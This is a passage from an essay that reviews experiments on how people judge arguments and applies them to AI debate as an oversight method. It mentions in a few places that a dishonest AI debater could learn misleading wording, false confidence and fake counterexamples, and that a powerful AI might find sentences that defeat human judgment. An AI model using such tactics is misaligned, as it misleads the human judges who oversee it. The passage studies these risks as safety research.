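Another group of commentators, Uleman, Kressel and Rim, pointed out that experimenters choose their strong and weak arguments by testing them on people beforehand, so naturally the strong ones persuade more. In a 1979 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students heard arguments for introducing a new final exam. One strong argument was that graduates of universities with such exams earned higher starting salaries, and one weak argument was that the exams were a tradition going back to the ancient Greeks. Students whom the exam would affect found the strong arguments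 much more persuasive than the weak ones. Mercier and Sperber replied that the salary figures really are better support for the exam. That is hard to deny, but the difference is so plain that the experiment is a very easy test of how well people evaluate arguments, and two capable AI debaters are unlikely to give a judge such an easy choice.

### What does a speaker gain from being biased?

Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning*, has a more basic objection to the evolutionary account. It would be useful to make other people believe whatever suits you. The myside bias, however, only helps you to make them believe what you already believe, true or false. If you convince your neighbours that you are right about where to find food, they may help you gather it, or they may get there first. Dogramaci goes through the possible cases:

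- If speaker and listener have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely as the listener to be the one who has misjudged it, so there is no general benefit in pushing the speaker's view.
- If the speaker has better evidence and knows it, the speaker can simply present the evidence, without any bias.
- If the speaker has better evidence without knowing it, a habit of pushing one's own view might bring that evidence out. But the same habit would lead speakers to push just as hard when their evidence was worse.

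Mercier, who read a draft, replied that it is best for each person to start by assuming they are right and let objective listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci wasn't persuaded that this works better than giving some ground as soon as someone disagrees.

*The Enigma of Reason* contains another possible answer, in a story about two engineers choosing a design for a bridge. Ella favours a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. Each could research the pros and cons of both designs. Alternatively, Ella could look only for points in favour of her design and against his, Dick could do the opposite, and then they could debate. They would still cover everything, but each would have to find only half as many arguments. Dogramaci grants that this may save effort on a bridge, but doubts that it explains a bias found in all kinds of reasoning. The considerations in most everyday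 choices aren't hard to find, and when people do miss them, the myside bias is usually to blame.

Arguments of this kind about bias matter little for AI debate, where developers assign each debater a side and training gives it a motive to win. Dogramaci also objects only to the theory's account of how people produce arguments. Dogramaci accepts Mercier and Sperber's view that listeners must be unbiased when they evaluate arguments, which is the ability a judge relies on.

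### Persuading others or finding the truth together

Wald and Smith, in *Collectivized Intellectualism*, agree that people reason best in groups but think the original benefit was more accurate beliefs. They compare reasoning to pack hunting. A wolf hunts to feed itself and its young, and it can catch larger prey with the pack than alone. Similarly, each member of a group can leave a discussion with better beliefs than anyone brought to it. The myside bias helps because each person builds the best case for one view, and the others catch the mistakes.

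Both theories fit the experiments, so Wald and Smith turn to the conditions in which early humans probably lived. Hunter-gatherer groups had at most a few hundred members, who knew one another well. Members could refuse to cooperate with a known liar, so they would seldom have needed arguments to make up for a lack of trust. But they constantly had to decide together where to look for food and when to move on. Wald and Smith conclude that reasoning more likely spread because it improved these decisions, and that its use in persuading distrustful listeners became important later.

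The weakness here is that people need arguments even when they trust each other's honesty. Sarah doesn't think Martin is lying about Brooklyn, but she doesn't trust his judgment enough to give up Soho on his word. Members of a small band must often have felt the same about where to hunt. But a couple choosing a home is also a good example of the joint decisions Wald and Smith have in mind, so the two theories are closer than they first appear. Wald and Smith don't rule out that both benefits mattered from the start.

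### Recognising arguments before making them

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, found it fairly compelling that people evolved explicit reasoning mainly to win arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, replied that this was "obviously false". He imagines a new gene that lets its first carrier recognise a more sophisticated kind of argument than anyone else can. Nobody else finds such arguments convincing yet, so the carrier can't win with them, and may even do worse by misjudging what will convince others. Searching for these arguments becomes useful only after many listeners can recognise them, so he concludes that the ability to recognise them must have spread for some other reason. Yudkowsky adds that if arguments had served only to sway people, it would be a mystery why the ones that sway people also help them build spaceships.

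Ngo agreed that reasoning isn't arbitrary and said that his summary might have been misleading. What he had in mind was a contest in which arguers tried to convince listeners, and listeners tried to tell more correct arguments from less correct ones. (Yudkowsky's separate worry, that a powerful AI could search for sentences that defeat human judgment altogether, concerns debate more directly.)

In 2011, Mercier and Sperber had already proposed an order of events that answers much of the objection. In their account, listeners first checked whether messages fitted what they knew, which protected them from false ones even before anybody offered arguments. Speakers then began to point out how well their messages fitted, which made it worthwhile for listeners to get better at judging such claims, and each side's improvements put pressure on the other. The first step is useful on its own, as Yudkowsky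 requires. It is less clear how each later step began, since a listener gains little from recognising a kind of argument that nobody makes. Wald and Smith face the same difficulty, and point out that cooperative traits such as pack hunting have evolved despite it.

If Yudkowsky is right, evaluation came before persuasion and was useful because it tracked the truth. That would count against the slogan about winning arguments, but not against the idea that people evaluate arguments better than they produce them.

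### The asymmetry without the evolutionary story

In their 2019 replies, Mercier and Sperber separate claims about what features reasoning has from claims about how well those features fit its supposed function. The production–evaluation asymmetry is a claim of the first kind. It could be real even if reasoning had evolved for collective truth-seeking, or if it were a side effect of something else, such as people taking more care over claims they don't already believe. Mercier and Sperber acknowledged in 2011 that other theories make most of the same predictions.

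The evolutionary account could also be broadly right even if the asymmetry is little use to a debate judge. An ability that evolved for arguments about food and commutes may not extend to category theory. Mercier and Sperber expect discussion to fail sometimes, for instance when the person with the correct answer reached it by luck or can't explain it. They say their theory would be in trouble if such failures outnumbered the successes.

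For questions without a provable answer, they expect good arguments to win but don't promise that the truth will. Their example is the geologists who argued against Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the early twentieth century. On this account, the geologists' reasoning was sound enough, but they were wrong because of what was known at the time. A judge who followed the better argument would have sided with the geologists.

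Mercier and Sperber claim that people evaluate challenging arguments objectively, but they admit this is far from generally accepted. They say that evidence of a deep bias against such arguments would count against their theory. Experimenters can look for that bias without knowing anything about how reasoning evolved.

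## Experiments on how people judge others' arguments, 2014 to 2017

Mercier and several colleagues looked for such a bias in three sets of experiments published between 2014 and 2017. The researchers mostly left out discussion so they could study how people evaluate arguments separately from how they produce them. Participants were in a position close to that of a debate judge. They each solved a puzzle alone, read an argument for a different answer, and could then change their own.

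### One argument against a first answer

In 2014, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris the three-question quiz that includes the bat-and-ball problem. After each answer, the student read one short printed argument and could change their mind. In a similar 1999 study, Keith Stanovich and Richard West had written the arguments themselves, but experts may find it easier to write a good argument for an answer they know is right. Trouche and colleagues therefore used explanations from other participants, two for each correct answer and two for each popular wrong one, roughly matched for length. One argument for the wrong answer, 10 cents, was that the bat costs $1 and the total is $1.10, so the ball has to cost 10 cents. One argument for the correct answer, 5 cents, showed that prices of 5 cents and $1.05 fit the problem.

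Students who had the wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases (45%) after reading an argument for the right one, while students who had the right answer switched in none of 35 cases after reading an argument for the wrong one. They weren't just following the more confident speaker, because the arguments were printed, with no tone of voice, and contained no phrases like "it's obvious".

Argument seems to work better than Meyer and Frederick's hint about 5 cents. Only 31% of people gave that answer after the hint, although this figure covers one problem and includes people who would have been right anyway. Still, in more than half of the Paris cases, a student read a sound argument, about a sentence long and requiring only simple mental arithmetic, and kept the wrong answer.

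### Is a married person looking at an unmarried one?

For their next experiments, Trouche and colleagues used a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

Most people choose "cannot be determined", because the puzzle doesn't reveal whether Linda is married. But there are only two possibilities:

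- If Linda is married, she is a married person looking at Patrick, who is unmarried.
- If Linda is unmarried, Paul is a married person looking at her.

The answer is yes in both cases, so nobody needs to know which case is true. People rarely think to try both, but anyone can follow the argument once they read it.

The researchers put the puzzle to 215 people online. They counted "yes" as correct only if the person could justify it, and set aside 30 people who had given an unusual answer or reason. That left 19 who had solved the puzzle and 166 who had made the standard mistake. Everyone then read one argument against their own answer. Sixty-five of the 166 (39%) switched to "yes", and 62 of those could explain why it was right. None of the 19 gave up the correct answer.

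The people who felt surest were not the hardest to persuade, as they should have been if people evaluate challenging arguments with a bias towards what they already think. Among people who had made the standard mistake, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About a third of those who were wrong had given the highest rating on the scale, which meant they were as confident in their answer as in the things they were most confident about.

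This differs from many earlier findings that people's beliefs affect how they judge arguments. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument they used was simple enough to produce a sudden insight before people started looking for objections. A follow-up, *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (2019), again found over four experiments that people's confidence in their own answer made no difference, though their trust in the source of the argument sometimes did.

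### An argument for each side

In one of the control experiments, 60 people answered the marriage puzzle and then, like debate judges, read arguments for both the correct answer ("yes") and the standard mistake ("cannot be determined"). Of the 50 who had made that mistake, 21 (42%) switched to the correct answer. All five who had been right kept their answer.

The opposing argument therefore did no visible harm, but it could hardly have done much. Its only point was that nobody knows whether Linda is married, which was already these people's reason for choosing "cannot be determined", and it didn't answer the argument for "yes". A capable debater defending the wrong answer would attack the reasoning about the two cases, or at least give the judge a new reason.

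Another control tested whether people were responding to the logic or only to the way the argument sounded. The researchers kept Paul, Linda and Patrick but changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The answer is yes if Linda is married and no if she isn't, so "cannot be determined" is correct and the old argument for "yes" is invalid. Participants read the same two arguments as before, and only one of the 26 who had started with the correct answer was swayed.

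This is good evidence that people attended to what the argument meant. But the flaw was fairly easy to spot, because the argument showed that a married person was looking at an unmarried one, which was no longer the question. Someone trying to mislead these readers would at least have rewritten the argument to fit the new question.

Finally, the researchers checked that they hadn't picked an unusually good argument for "yes" and an unusually bad one against it. They randomly drew five arguments for each answer from those participants had written. With these, 41 of 83 people (49%) corrected their mistake, and none of the 20 who had been right switched.

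### What an argument gains and what it loses

To work out whether arguments make judges more accurate, it isn't enough to count the people they correct. Let A be the share of judges who are right before they read the arguments, c the share of wrong judges whom the arguments correct, and e the share of right judges whom the arguments mislead. The judges who end up right are those who were right and stayed right, plus those who were wrong and switched:

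accuracy after = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)c

In the main experiment with the marriage puzzle, 10% of participants had the right answer before reading (A). After reading, 39% of those who had been wrong switched to the right answer (c), and none of those who had been right switched to a wrong one (e). Accuracy after reading was therefore 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.39, or 45%.

Accuracy rises only if (1 − A)c is greater than Ae, that is, if the arguments correct more people than they mislead. This happens easily when nine people in ten start out wrong. If the participants had understood nothing and 39% of them had simply given in when contradicted, c and e would both have been 39%, and accuracy would still have risen from 10% to 41%. The rise to 45% is therefore poor evidence that people can tell good arguments from bad ones.

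The 19 people who had been right provide better evidence. If each of them had a 39% chance of giving in, the chance that all 19 would hold firm would be less than one in 10,000.

But 19 people are too few to show that e is zero. If e were 15%, the chance that none of them would switch would be 0.85¹⁹, or about 5%, so the result is just compatible with a rate that high. If we add the people who had been right in the two controls with the same puzzle, none of 44 switched, which lowers the limit to about 7%.

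An e of 15% would have made little difference here, since accuracy would still have reached 44%. But if 90% of judges started with the correct answer and c were still 39%, the same e would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. If judges start at 50%, as they would if guessing between two answers, accuracy rises only if c is greater than e. Puzzles that nearly everyone gets wrong at first are a good way to measure c, but they leave very few people on whom to measure e.

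The 19 people who had been right were also unusual because they had worked out the answer and could explain it. The researchers had excluded nine others who said "yes" for a bad reason. A judge who happens to favour the right answer on a question beyond their knowledge probably resembles those nine more than the 19, because the judge has a hunch and no explanation. An argument for the wrong answer may change that judge's mind quite easily.

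### The same puzzle in a discussion

Trouche and colleagues also gave the marriage puzzle to 98 students at the University of Neuchâtel, who worked on it alone and then in groups of three to five. In the 22 groups analysed, 22% of the students were right before the discussion and 63% afterwards. All 11 groups with at least one correct member adopted the correct answer. In five of them, one member convinced the others, who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had started out wrong. Groups of ten-year-olds did nearly as well on two arithmetic problems, though not on a third about a stamp collector.

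Discussion seems to correct far more people than a printed argument does. In a discussion, a listener can ask what happens if Linda is unmarried, and the speaker can rephrase the point. However, the researchers had told the groups to reach a consensus, so some members may have agreed without being convinced.

To find out who had understood, the researchers then had everyone solve two new puzzles alone. In one, which had the same structure as the original, the person on the second floor of a building has no dog, the person on the fourth floor has one, and students had to say whether someone without a dog lives just below someone with a dog. The other looked similar, but its answer was "cannot be determined", so nobody could get both right by always choosing "yes". Of the 55 students whose groups had found the correct answer to the original puzzle, 31 solved both new ones.

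A twelfth group with a correct member ended up with the wrong answer. Its members argued that "married" and "not married" might not cover everybody, since widowers and people in civil unions don't fit clearly into either. Trouche and colleagues considered this a defensible reading by people who had understood the logic and left the group out of the analysis.

That is reasonable in a study of whether groups can follow the logic, but the case is interesting for AI debate because a debater assigned "cannot be determined" would have good reason to use the same objection. A widower is not married, so the objection fails on a strict reading. But it is clever, it challenges the step on which the correct argument depends, and it prevailed in a group where someone had already solved the puzzle.

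### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

These results show that people can evaluate arguments fairly well, but not that they evaluate other people's arguments more strictly than their own. To test that, researchers need people to judge the same argument both as their own and as someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a trick to arrange this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They had 237 people online solve five short logic problems and write down a reason for each answer. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument that supposedly came from somebody else.

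On the fourth problem, the reminder was false. The "other person's" answer and argument were what the participant had written a few minutes earlier. The answer shown as the participant's own was the valid one if they had been wrong, and a popular invalid one if they had been right.

About half of the participants didn't notice. The table shows how 108 of them reacted to what was really their own argument.

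| The argument was for | Accepted it | Rejected it | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| a valid answer | 26 | 18 | 41% |
| an invalid answer | 22 | 42 | 66% |

Overall, they rejected 56% of the arguments that they had recently thought good enough to write down. Some of these rejections may have come from loyalty to the answer they believed was theirs, rather than from scrutiny of the argument. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, used the same manipulation with estimates of life expectancy in different countries, without any arguments. People still leaned towards whichever number they believed was theirs. In the first of the 2018 experiments, they moved on average only 39% of the way back towards the estimate they had actually made.

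People's tendency to keep the answer they believe is theirs also makes another of the 2016 results look better than it is. The share of valid answers to the switched problem rose from 41% to 62%. But everyone who had been wrong was now shown the valid answer as their own, so 59% would have been right if all participants had ignored the argument and kept the answer presented as theirs.

The difference between the 66% and 41% rejection rates is more convincing, because loyalty alone should lead people to reject arguments for valid and invalid answers equally often. It also allows a rough estimate of how likely an answer is to be valid when a judge accepts the argument for it. If people judged 100 arguments for valid answers and 100 for invalid ones, they would accept 59 of the first group and 34 of the second at the rates in the table. About 63% of the accepted arguments would then be for valid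 answers, compared with 50% of all the arguments. A developer who rewarded every accepted argument would still reward a wrong answer more than a third of the time. A judge who can compare two opposing arguments may do better.

The researchers ran a second experiment, with 174 people, to check whether people had got better at the problems simply by seeing them again. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument and could change their answer. Having to write an argument didn't improve their answers. For one problem, the researchers later presented each participant's own argument as a stranger's. People who didn't notice this had changed 24% of their valid answers and 20% of their invalid ones when writing their arguments. When they judged the same arguments as a stranger's, they rejected 43% of those for valid answers and 69% of those for invalid ones.

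This is the most direct evidence for the production–evaluation asymmetry. People who had shown no sign of distinguishing their good answers from their bad ones while defending them could do so, to some extent, once they thought the answers were someone else's. The participants also disagreed with the conclusion when they saw it again, or believed they did. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement is what makes people careful, and that people are just as lazy with a stranger's argument if they like its conclusion.

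### The people who noticed

When the researchers explained the trick at the end of the first experiment, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. The researchers had to exclude them from the analysis because someone who recognises their own argument isn't evaluating a stranger's. Many of them may not have noticed it, since only 32% could identify the problem that the researchers had altered.

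The exclusion matters because those who had solved the altered problem were more likely to say they had noticed (64%) than those who had got it wrong (41%). The blogger Neuroskeptic (2015), in a post with the same title as the paper, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggests that some of the remaining participants weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

If so, the estimate of 63% could be wrong in either direction. People who forget what they wrote a few minutes ago may also read carelessly, in which case an attentive judge would do better. But careless people probably also write worse arguments, which are easier to reject. Some of their valid answers must have been guesses, since each problem had only five options, and a careful reader should reject a bad reason even when the answer is right.

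The other four problems provide a partial check, because the researchers didn't switch the labels on those and could include everyone. On most of them, both those who had noticed the trick and those who hadn't were more likely to reject an argument for an invalid answer than one for a valid answer. But the researchers had written those arguments, so these problems show that people who noticed the trick also distinguish between valid and invalid answers, but not that they judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own.

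### How a correct answer spreads

A person who has accepted an argument may only be repeating it, so Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested whether people who had just been convinced could convince others. They gave the bat-and-ball problem and the marriage puzzle to 226 first-year students in Lyon, seated in 12 groups averaging 19 people. Each student first answered alone, several times over about five minutes. In six of the groups, students then discussed the problem with their neighbours. In the other six, they could look at their neighbours' answers but not speak.

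In the groups that talked, the correct answer spread from neighbour to neighbour until everyone accepted it, provided that somebody had it at the start. This happened even in a group where only two of 14 students started with it and in another where only three of 24 did. In the silent groups, seeing other people's answers didn't speed up improvement. One of the talking groups started with no correct member, and nobody in it found the answer during discussion. They kept the common wrong answer, whereas some of Moshman and Geil's groups had discovered the answer to the selection task together.

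The researchers then passed written arguments along chains of people online. Each person who had started out wrong on the marriage puzzle and been convinced by an argument wrote a new one, and the next group read a selection of these. After eight rounds, the arguments were as convincing as at the start. The researchers passed on only complete and correct arguments, which made a total loss of persuasiveness very unlikely. Participants don't seem to have copied the arguments they read, since they often changed the wording a good deal and some wrote more elaborate explanations.

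In a related experiment, some participants read only a fragment of the argument, such as a remark that Linda's marital status didn't matter. Fragments convinced 22% of the people who had been wrong, while complete arguments convinced 50%. But 18 of the 26 people whom a fragment convinced then wrote out the full reasoning about the two cases. They must have worked out the missing part themselves, as one would hope a debate judge would do after hearing an incomplete argument.

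Claidière and colleagues also tested the effect of giving people other grounds for switching. They told some participants that 45 of 50 earlier participants had answered "yes". Nobody who had been wrong changed their mind. When the researchers added an argument for each side, 62% switched to the correct answer if they were told the majority favoured it, and 47% if they were told the majority opposed it. This difference could be due to chance. Both figures are reasonably consistent with the 42% from the earlier control in which people read both arguments.

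Authority had more effect. The experimenters told another group that the correct answer was "yes", and 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it. When the experimenters also explained the answer, 78% did. Most of those who accepted the answer without an explanation couldn't justify it afterwards. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* notes that none of them told the next person they had relied on an expert, and that they made up bad arguments instead. The researchers showed three of these arguments to 35 people who had been wrong, and only one of the 35 ended up with both the correct answer and a correct justification.

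These results suggest that people are demanding judges who want to see for themselves why an answer is right. This is useful when a debater relies on popularity or a confident tone, but less so when the answer is right for reasons the judge can't follow. Of the participants who had answered a simple puzzle incorrectly, six in ten rejected the correct answer even when the experimenters vouched for it. A debater who could offer only its word would probably persuade no more of them.

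### Short, sincere and easy to check

Nearly all the arguments in these experiments were only a few sentences long. Claidière and colleagues contrast their chains with a 1932 experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed on longer arguments and almost nothing survived after a few retellings. Bartlett's participants were trying to memorise the text and had no reason to care about it, so length may not be the only reason so little survived. But the judge of a debate about a long proof or a research project would have to keep far more in mind than Linda's two possibilities.

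The people who wrote the arguments for wrong answers mostly believed them. They stopped at the first reason that seemed good enough, as Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts, and nobody tested different versions to see which misled the most readers. The wording may matter a good deal. Among the five randomly chosen arguments for "yes" in the 2014 control, the least effective convinced 33% of readers and the most effective 63%, though the samples were small. Training would push a dishonest debater to find the most effective version for its side.

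The students who discussed the puzzles also had a common incentive to get them right. Mercier and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* both list this among the conditions under which discussion helps. A debater assigned to argue for the wrong answer does not have that incentive.

Most importantly, readers could check the answers themselves. Trouche and colleagues say their results depend on this, citing Laughlin and Ellis's recognition condition. Nearly everyone who read the invalid argument about the altered marriage puzzle could reread the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick and see that the argument no longer answered the question. A judge who hears Alice and Bob argue over whether two free groups are the same object has nothing comparable to check, so these experiments don't provide an estimate of c or e for that judge.

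## When listeners cannot recognise the correct argument: evidence since 1967

In some experiments, discussion has favoured the wrong answer or given the right one no advantage. Each time, at least one of Laughlin and Ellis's four conditions for demonstrating an answer seems to have failed, and which one failed matters for AI debate. A capable debater could give a clearer explanation than a group member who explains things badly, but it could do much less for a listener who lacks the knowledge to follow any explanation.

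### The stamp collector's profit

A stamp collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. How much has he made? He has paid €140 and received €160, so he has made €20. People who give the popular wrong answer, €10, reason that he gained €10 on the first sale, lost €10 by buying the stamp back for more than he had sold it for, and gained €10 on the second sale. But the second gain already takes the €80 into account, so subtracting another €10 counts that purchase twice.

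Groups of ten-year-olds tested by Trouche and colleagues did less well on this problem than on the other two. Discussion still raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 56%, but of the 13 groups with at least one member who had the right answer beforehand, only eight adopted it. On the other two problems, 14 of 15 such groups did. Johnson and Torcivia found much the same in 1967, when they gave pairs of adults an older version of the puzzle, about a horse trader.

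The children who had the right answer could usually explain how they got it, by adding and subtracting the payments. Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children found it harder to explain why the other answer was wrong. One way to explain it is to suppose that the collector buys a different stamp the second time. The payments and the profit stay the same, but there no longer seems to be a loss between the two trades. In an earlier study of undergraduates, this change cut the share who gave the popular wrong answer from 46% to 12%.

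The listeners probably knew enough to recognise the solution. In some classes the experimenter explained the stamp problem instead of letting groups discuss it, and 57% of those children then solved a new version alone, compared with 57% and 55% for the other two problems. The groups therefore mainly failed to meet the fourth condition, that the member with the correct answer can demonstrate it. A strong AI debater should be able to meet this condition, since it could think of the second stamp.

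### Following the more confident person

On the stamp problem, the children may also have deferred to whoever seemed surest. When the person with the correct answer was not the most confident member, that answer won in four of seven groups on the stamp problem, compared with 11 of 12 on the other two problems. But the correct answer to the stamp problem did only slightly better when the most confident member was right, winning in four of six groups. The pattern is clearer when confidence is averaged across everyone who held each answer. The correct answer won in one of the four groups where its supporters were less confident on average, and in seven of the other nine. Thirteen groups are too few to settle whether the children deferred to confidence.

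Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) found a stronger sign of deference in pairs of people solving easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong adopted the wrong answer. This result is worrying because easy mathematics meets Laughlin and Ellis's conditions about as well as any task can. However, both partners may have been wrong in some of the seven pairs, so fewer than seven people may have given up a correct answer.

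Deferring to the more confident partner wasn't a bad strategy for these people either. That partner was right in 24 of the 36 pairs, so someone who always deferred would have been right two thirds of the time without following any of the arguments. Confidence is a useful sign when speakers are sincere and want the same thing as the listener. It is much less useful when the speaker benefits from persuading the listener whether or not the claim is true, as a used-car dealer does. An AI debater is in the same position because training rewards whatever tone wins, so the debater with the wrong answer can learn to sound as sure as its opponent.

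Aramovich and Larson also found that confidence influenced people's preferences during a discussion more than correctness did. Trouche and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that some people with the right answer may have guessed it and so could not explain it. In their own group experiments, which excluded such guesses, correct members nearly always prevailed except on the stamp problem.

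### Believable conclusions that don't follow

Every argument for a false answer contains either a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. A debate judge therefore has to reject bad arguments as well as recognise good ones. If the judge accepts bad arguments, a dishonest debater can win with them, and training will teach the debater to produce more.

Massolo and colleagues tested how well discussion helps people to spot steps that don't follow. They gave 239 Argentinian students eight short arguments, each with two premises and a conclusion. Half the arguments were valid, and half had a believable conclusion. The students had to say whether each conclusion followed logically, either alone or in groups of three to five that had to agree on an answer. One of the invalid arguments was, in essence:

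- There are no writers among actresses.
- At least one actress is a famous woman.
- So at least one writer isn't a famous woman.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If every writer were a famous woman and the actresses were other famous women, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false.

Groups averaged 6.07 correct answers out of eight, compared with 5.70 for individuals. The whole improvement came from their answers about valid arguments. The table converts the study's scores into the share of arguments that people accepted as valid.

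| Type of argument | Accepted by individuals | Accepted by groups |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 84% | 94% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 53% | 68% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 39% | 50% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 12% | 9% |

Groups accepted more of the valid arguments than individuals did, but also more of the invalid ones whose conclusions sounded true. As a result, a group's approval was no better a guide to validity than an individual's. For both groups and individuals, about 73% of the arguments they accepted were valid. Among arguments with believable conclusions, the share was slightly lower for groups (65%) than for individuals (68%).

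The difference on invalid, believable arguments was statistically significant, but the test understated the uncertainty because it counted every student in a group as a separate case, although the members had given one joint answer. In a second study, 115 other students answered alone and then in groups. Their scores on these arguments again fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that discussion didn't help with invalid arguments than that it did harm.

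Massolo and colleagues offer an explanation based on how individuals handle such problems. People who already believe a conclusion look for a situation in which it and the premises are all true, and stop once they find one. But an invalid argument can also have true premises and a true conclusion, so finding such a situation doesn't show that the argument is valid. A group is just more likely than one person to find one. To show that the argument is invalid, somebody has to look for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and perhaps nobody in the group has a reason to.

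Debate gives the opposing debater a reason to look for a counterexample, because that debater wins by finding one. The judge can then easily check the counterexample, such as a world where all writers are famous women. But a dishonest debater can also offer fake counterexamples to valid arguments, so a judge who can't tell real ones from fake ones gains nothing from this.

### When listeners lack the concept

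In 1993, Levin and Druyan reported that schoolchildren did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. The more confident children had persuaded their classmates of a wrong answer. On a different problem, the children with the right answer had often convinced the others. Trouche and colleagues point out that the first problem required 13-year-olds to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, a concept they had probably never heard of.

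A merry-go-round shows why listeners can find it hard to recognise the correct argument. Suppose one child sits near the centre and another at the edge, and someone asks whether they are moving at the same speed. They start and finish every turn together, which is a good reason to say yes. But the child at the edge covers more ground in the same time, so that child is faster in the ordinary sense. The two children have only the same angular speed, which is the angle they turn through each second. A listener with a single notion of speed hears two sensible arguments and can't see that they are about different things.

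Alice's argument about the two free groups works the same way, because only someone who understands isomorphism can see why it doesn't settle the matter.

Stanovich and West's 1999 study found another such failure, in conditions fairly close to an AI debate. Participants answered a problem, then read one argument for the standard answer (the one experts regard as correct) and one against it. On most problems, more people moved to the standard answer than away from it. But on base-rate problems, which ask people to combine a piece of evidence with how common something is, the arguments for the standard answer were no more convincing than those against it.

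A well-known base-rate problem concerns a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness to an accident says that the taxi was blue, and tests show that this witness names the right colour 80% of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was blue? Out of 100 taxis, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but would also call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. The probability is therefore

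12 / (12 + 17) = 41%.

Many people say 80%. They can defend this by repeating that the witness is right 80% of the time, and a listener who doesn't know Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the calculation, may find this more natural than counting imaginary taxis. A cleverer defender could object that the mix of taxis in the city is weak evidence of which ones are on a particular street at night. That is a reasonable doubt about how to apply the theorem, and even a listener who can do the arithmetic would struggle to resolve it.

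Trouche and colleagues note that specialists argued for a long time over the correct answers to base-rate problems and still disagree about some of them. So the first condition, an agreed system for settling the question, may have failed along with the recognition condition. Either way, a judge who started out guessing between two answers would gain nothing from such arguments. In Levin and Druyan's problem, the arguments left the listeners worse off.

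### Estimates, forecasts and diagnoses

Some questions have a correct answer that nobody in the discussion can prove. Mercier lists five such tasks on which groups nevertheless did better than individuals: detecting lies, forecasting economic and political events, solving biology problems in class, making medical diagnoses and making judicial decisions. The gains were up to about 30%, whereas discussion of logic and mathematics problems often doubled or tripled the success rate. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of discussion on the five tasks, because a higher starting rate leaves less room for improvement. A success rate of 20% can triple, but one of 55% can't double.

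It is less clear what these listeners were responding to. Mercier cites studies in which exchanging arguments was critical to the improvement, which suggests that people did weigh reasons. But they may already have known a lot about the subject. A doctor who hears a colleague's argument for a diagnosis has the training to assess it. Mercier writes that students need the right conceptual tools before they can solve a problem together, and that discussion mostly spreads and combines the insights they already have.

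People can make their numerical estimates much more accurate without assessing any reasons. Suppose three people guess that the Empire State Building has 20, 60 and 150 elevators. The correct number is 73, so they are wrong by 48 on average. If all three adopt the average of their guesses, 77, each is wrong by only 4, even though nobody has given a reason. Better individual estimates after a discussion are therefore weak evidence that arguments helped. An improvement in the group's average estimate is stronger evidence, because that average stays the same when everyone simply adopts it.

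Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, measured both. At science events in 11 French towns, they asked 1,958 visitors questions that included the one about elevators and another about the number of goals in the 2010 football World Cup. People answered alone for five minutes, then discussed the question with their neighbours for ten. Their individual estimates became more accurate, and the average estimate either improved or stayed about as accurate as before. Mercier and Claidière also cite studies in which discussion increased accuracy substantially more than just seeing other people's answers did.

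Reasons therefore seem to help, but a discussion also reveals who has visited the building or watched the tournament, and listeners can take that person's word without weighing an argument. Other results on estimation are mixed. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) found that online discussion improved estimates of quantities such as the share of American deaths due to heart attacks. *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions*, which used groups of three, seven and eleven students, found that averaging the estimates of people who had not interacted was somewhat more accurate than letting groups exchange feedback.

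What people discuss may explain some of the difference. In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Stafford describes three experiments by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues (2025) in which people estimated unfamiliar quantities in online chats. Some groups compared and combined their guesses, while others broke the question into parts. For example, they could estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower by agreeing on the number of storeys in a building that tall and the height of each storey, then multiplying. Groups that relied more on this method made smaller errors. In a second experiment, groups instructed to use it did better than groups told to share their numbers, but the margin was small to medium and each condition had only 30 groups. People who used the method alone and then had their answers averaged gained less.

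This resembles what a debate judge needs, because breaking up a question turns part of it into something the listener can check. A person who doesn't know how tall the Eiffel Tower is may still know that a storey isn't ten metres high, and can object if somebody says it is. This works because the parts are familiar, unlike those of a proof in category theory.

Correct answers are even harder to identify for questions of value. Mercier and Claidière also asked how much money a worker should receive for losing a little finger in an accident. They used this question only as a comparison and didn't expect discussion to shift the answers in any particular direction. If it had, they would have had no correct figure to judge the answers against. Mercier and Landemore (2012) think that results from logic problems can be "partially translated" to political questions such as whether to raise the retirement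 age. That seems fair for the factual parts of such a question, such as how much the change would save. It is much harder to say whether there is a correct answer, and what it would be, when the question is whether the saving is worth two more years of work.

### The novice and the two experts

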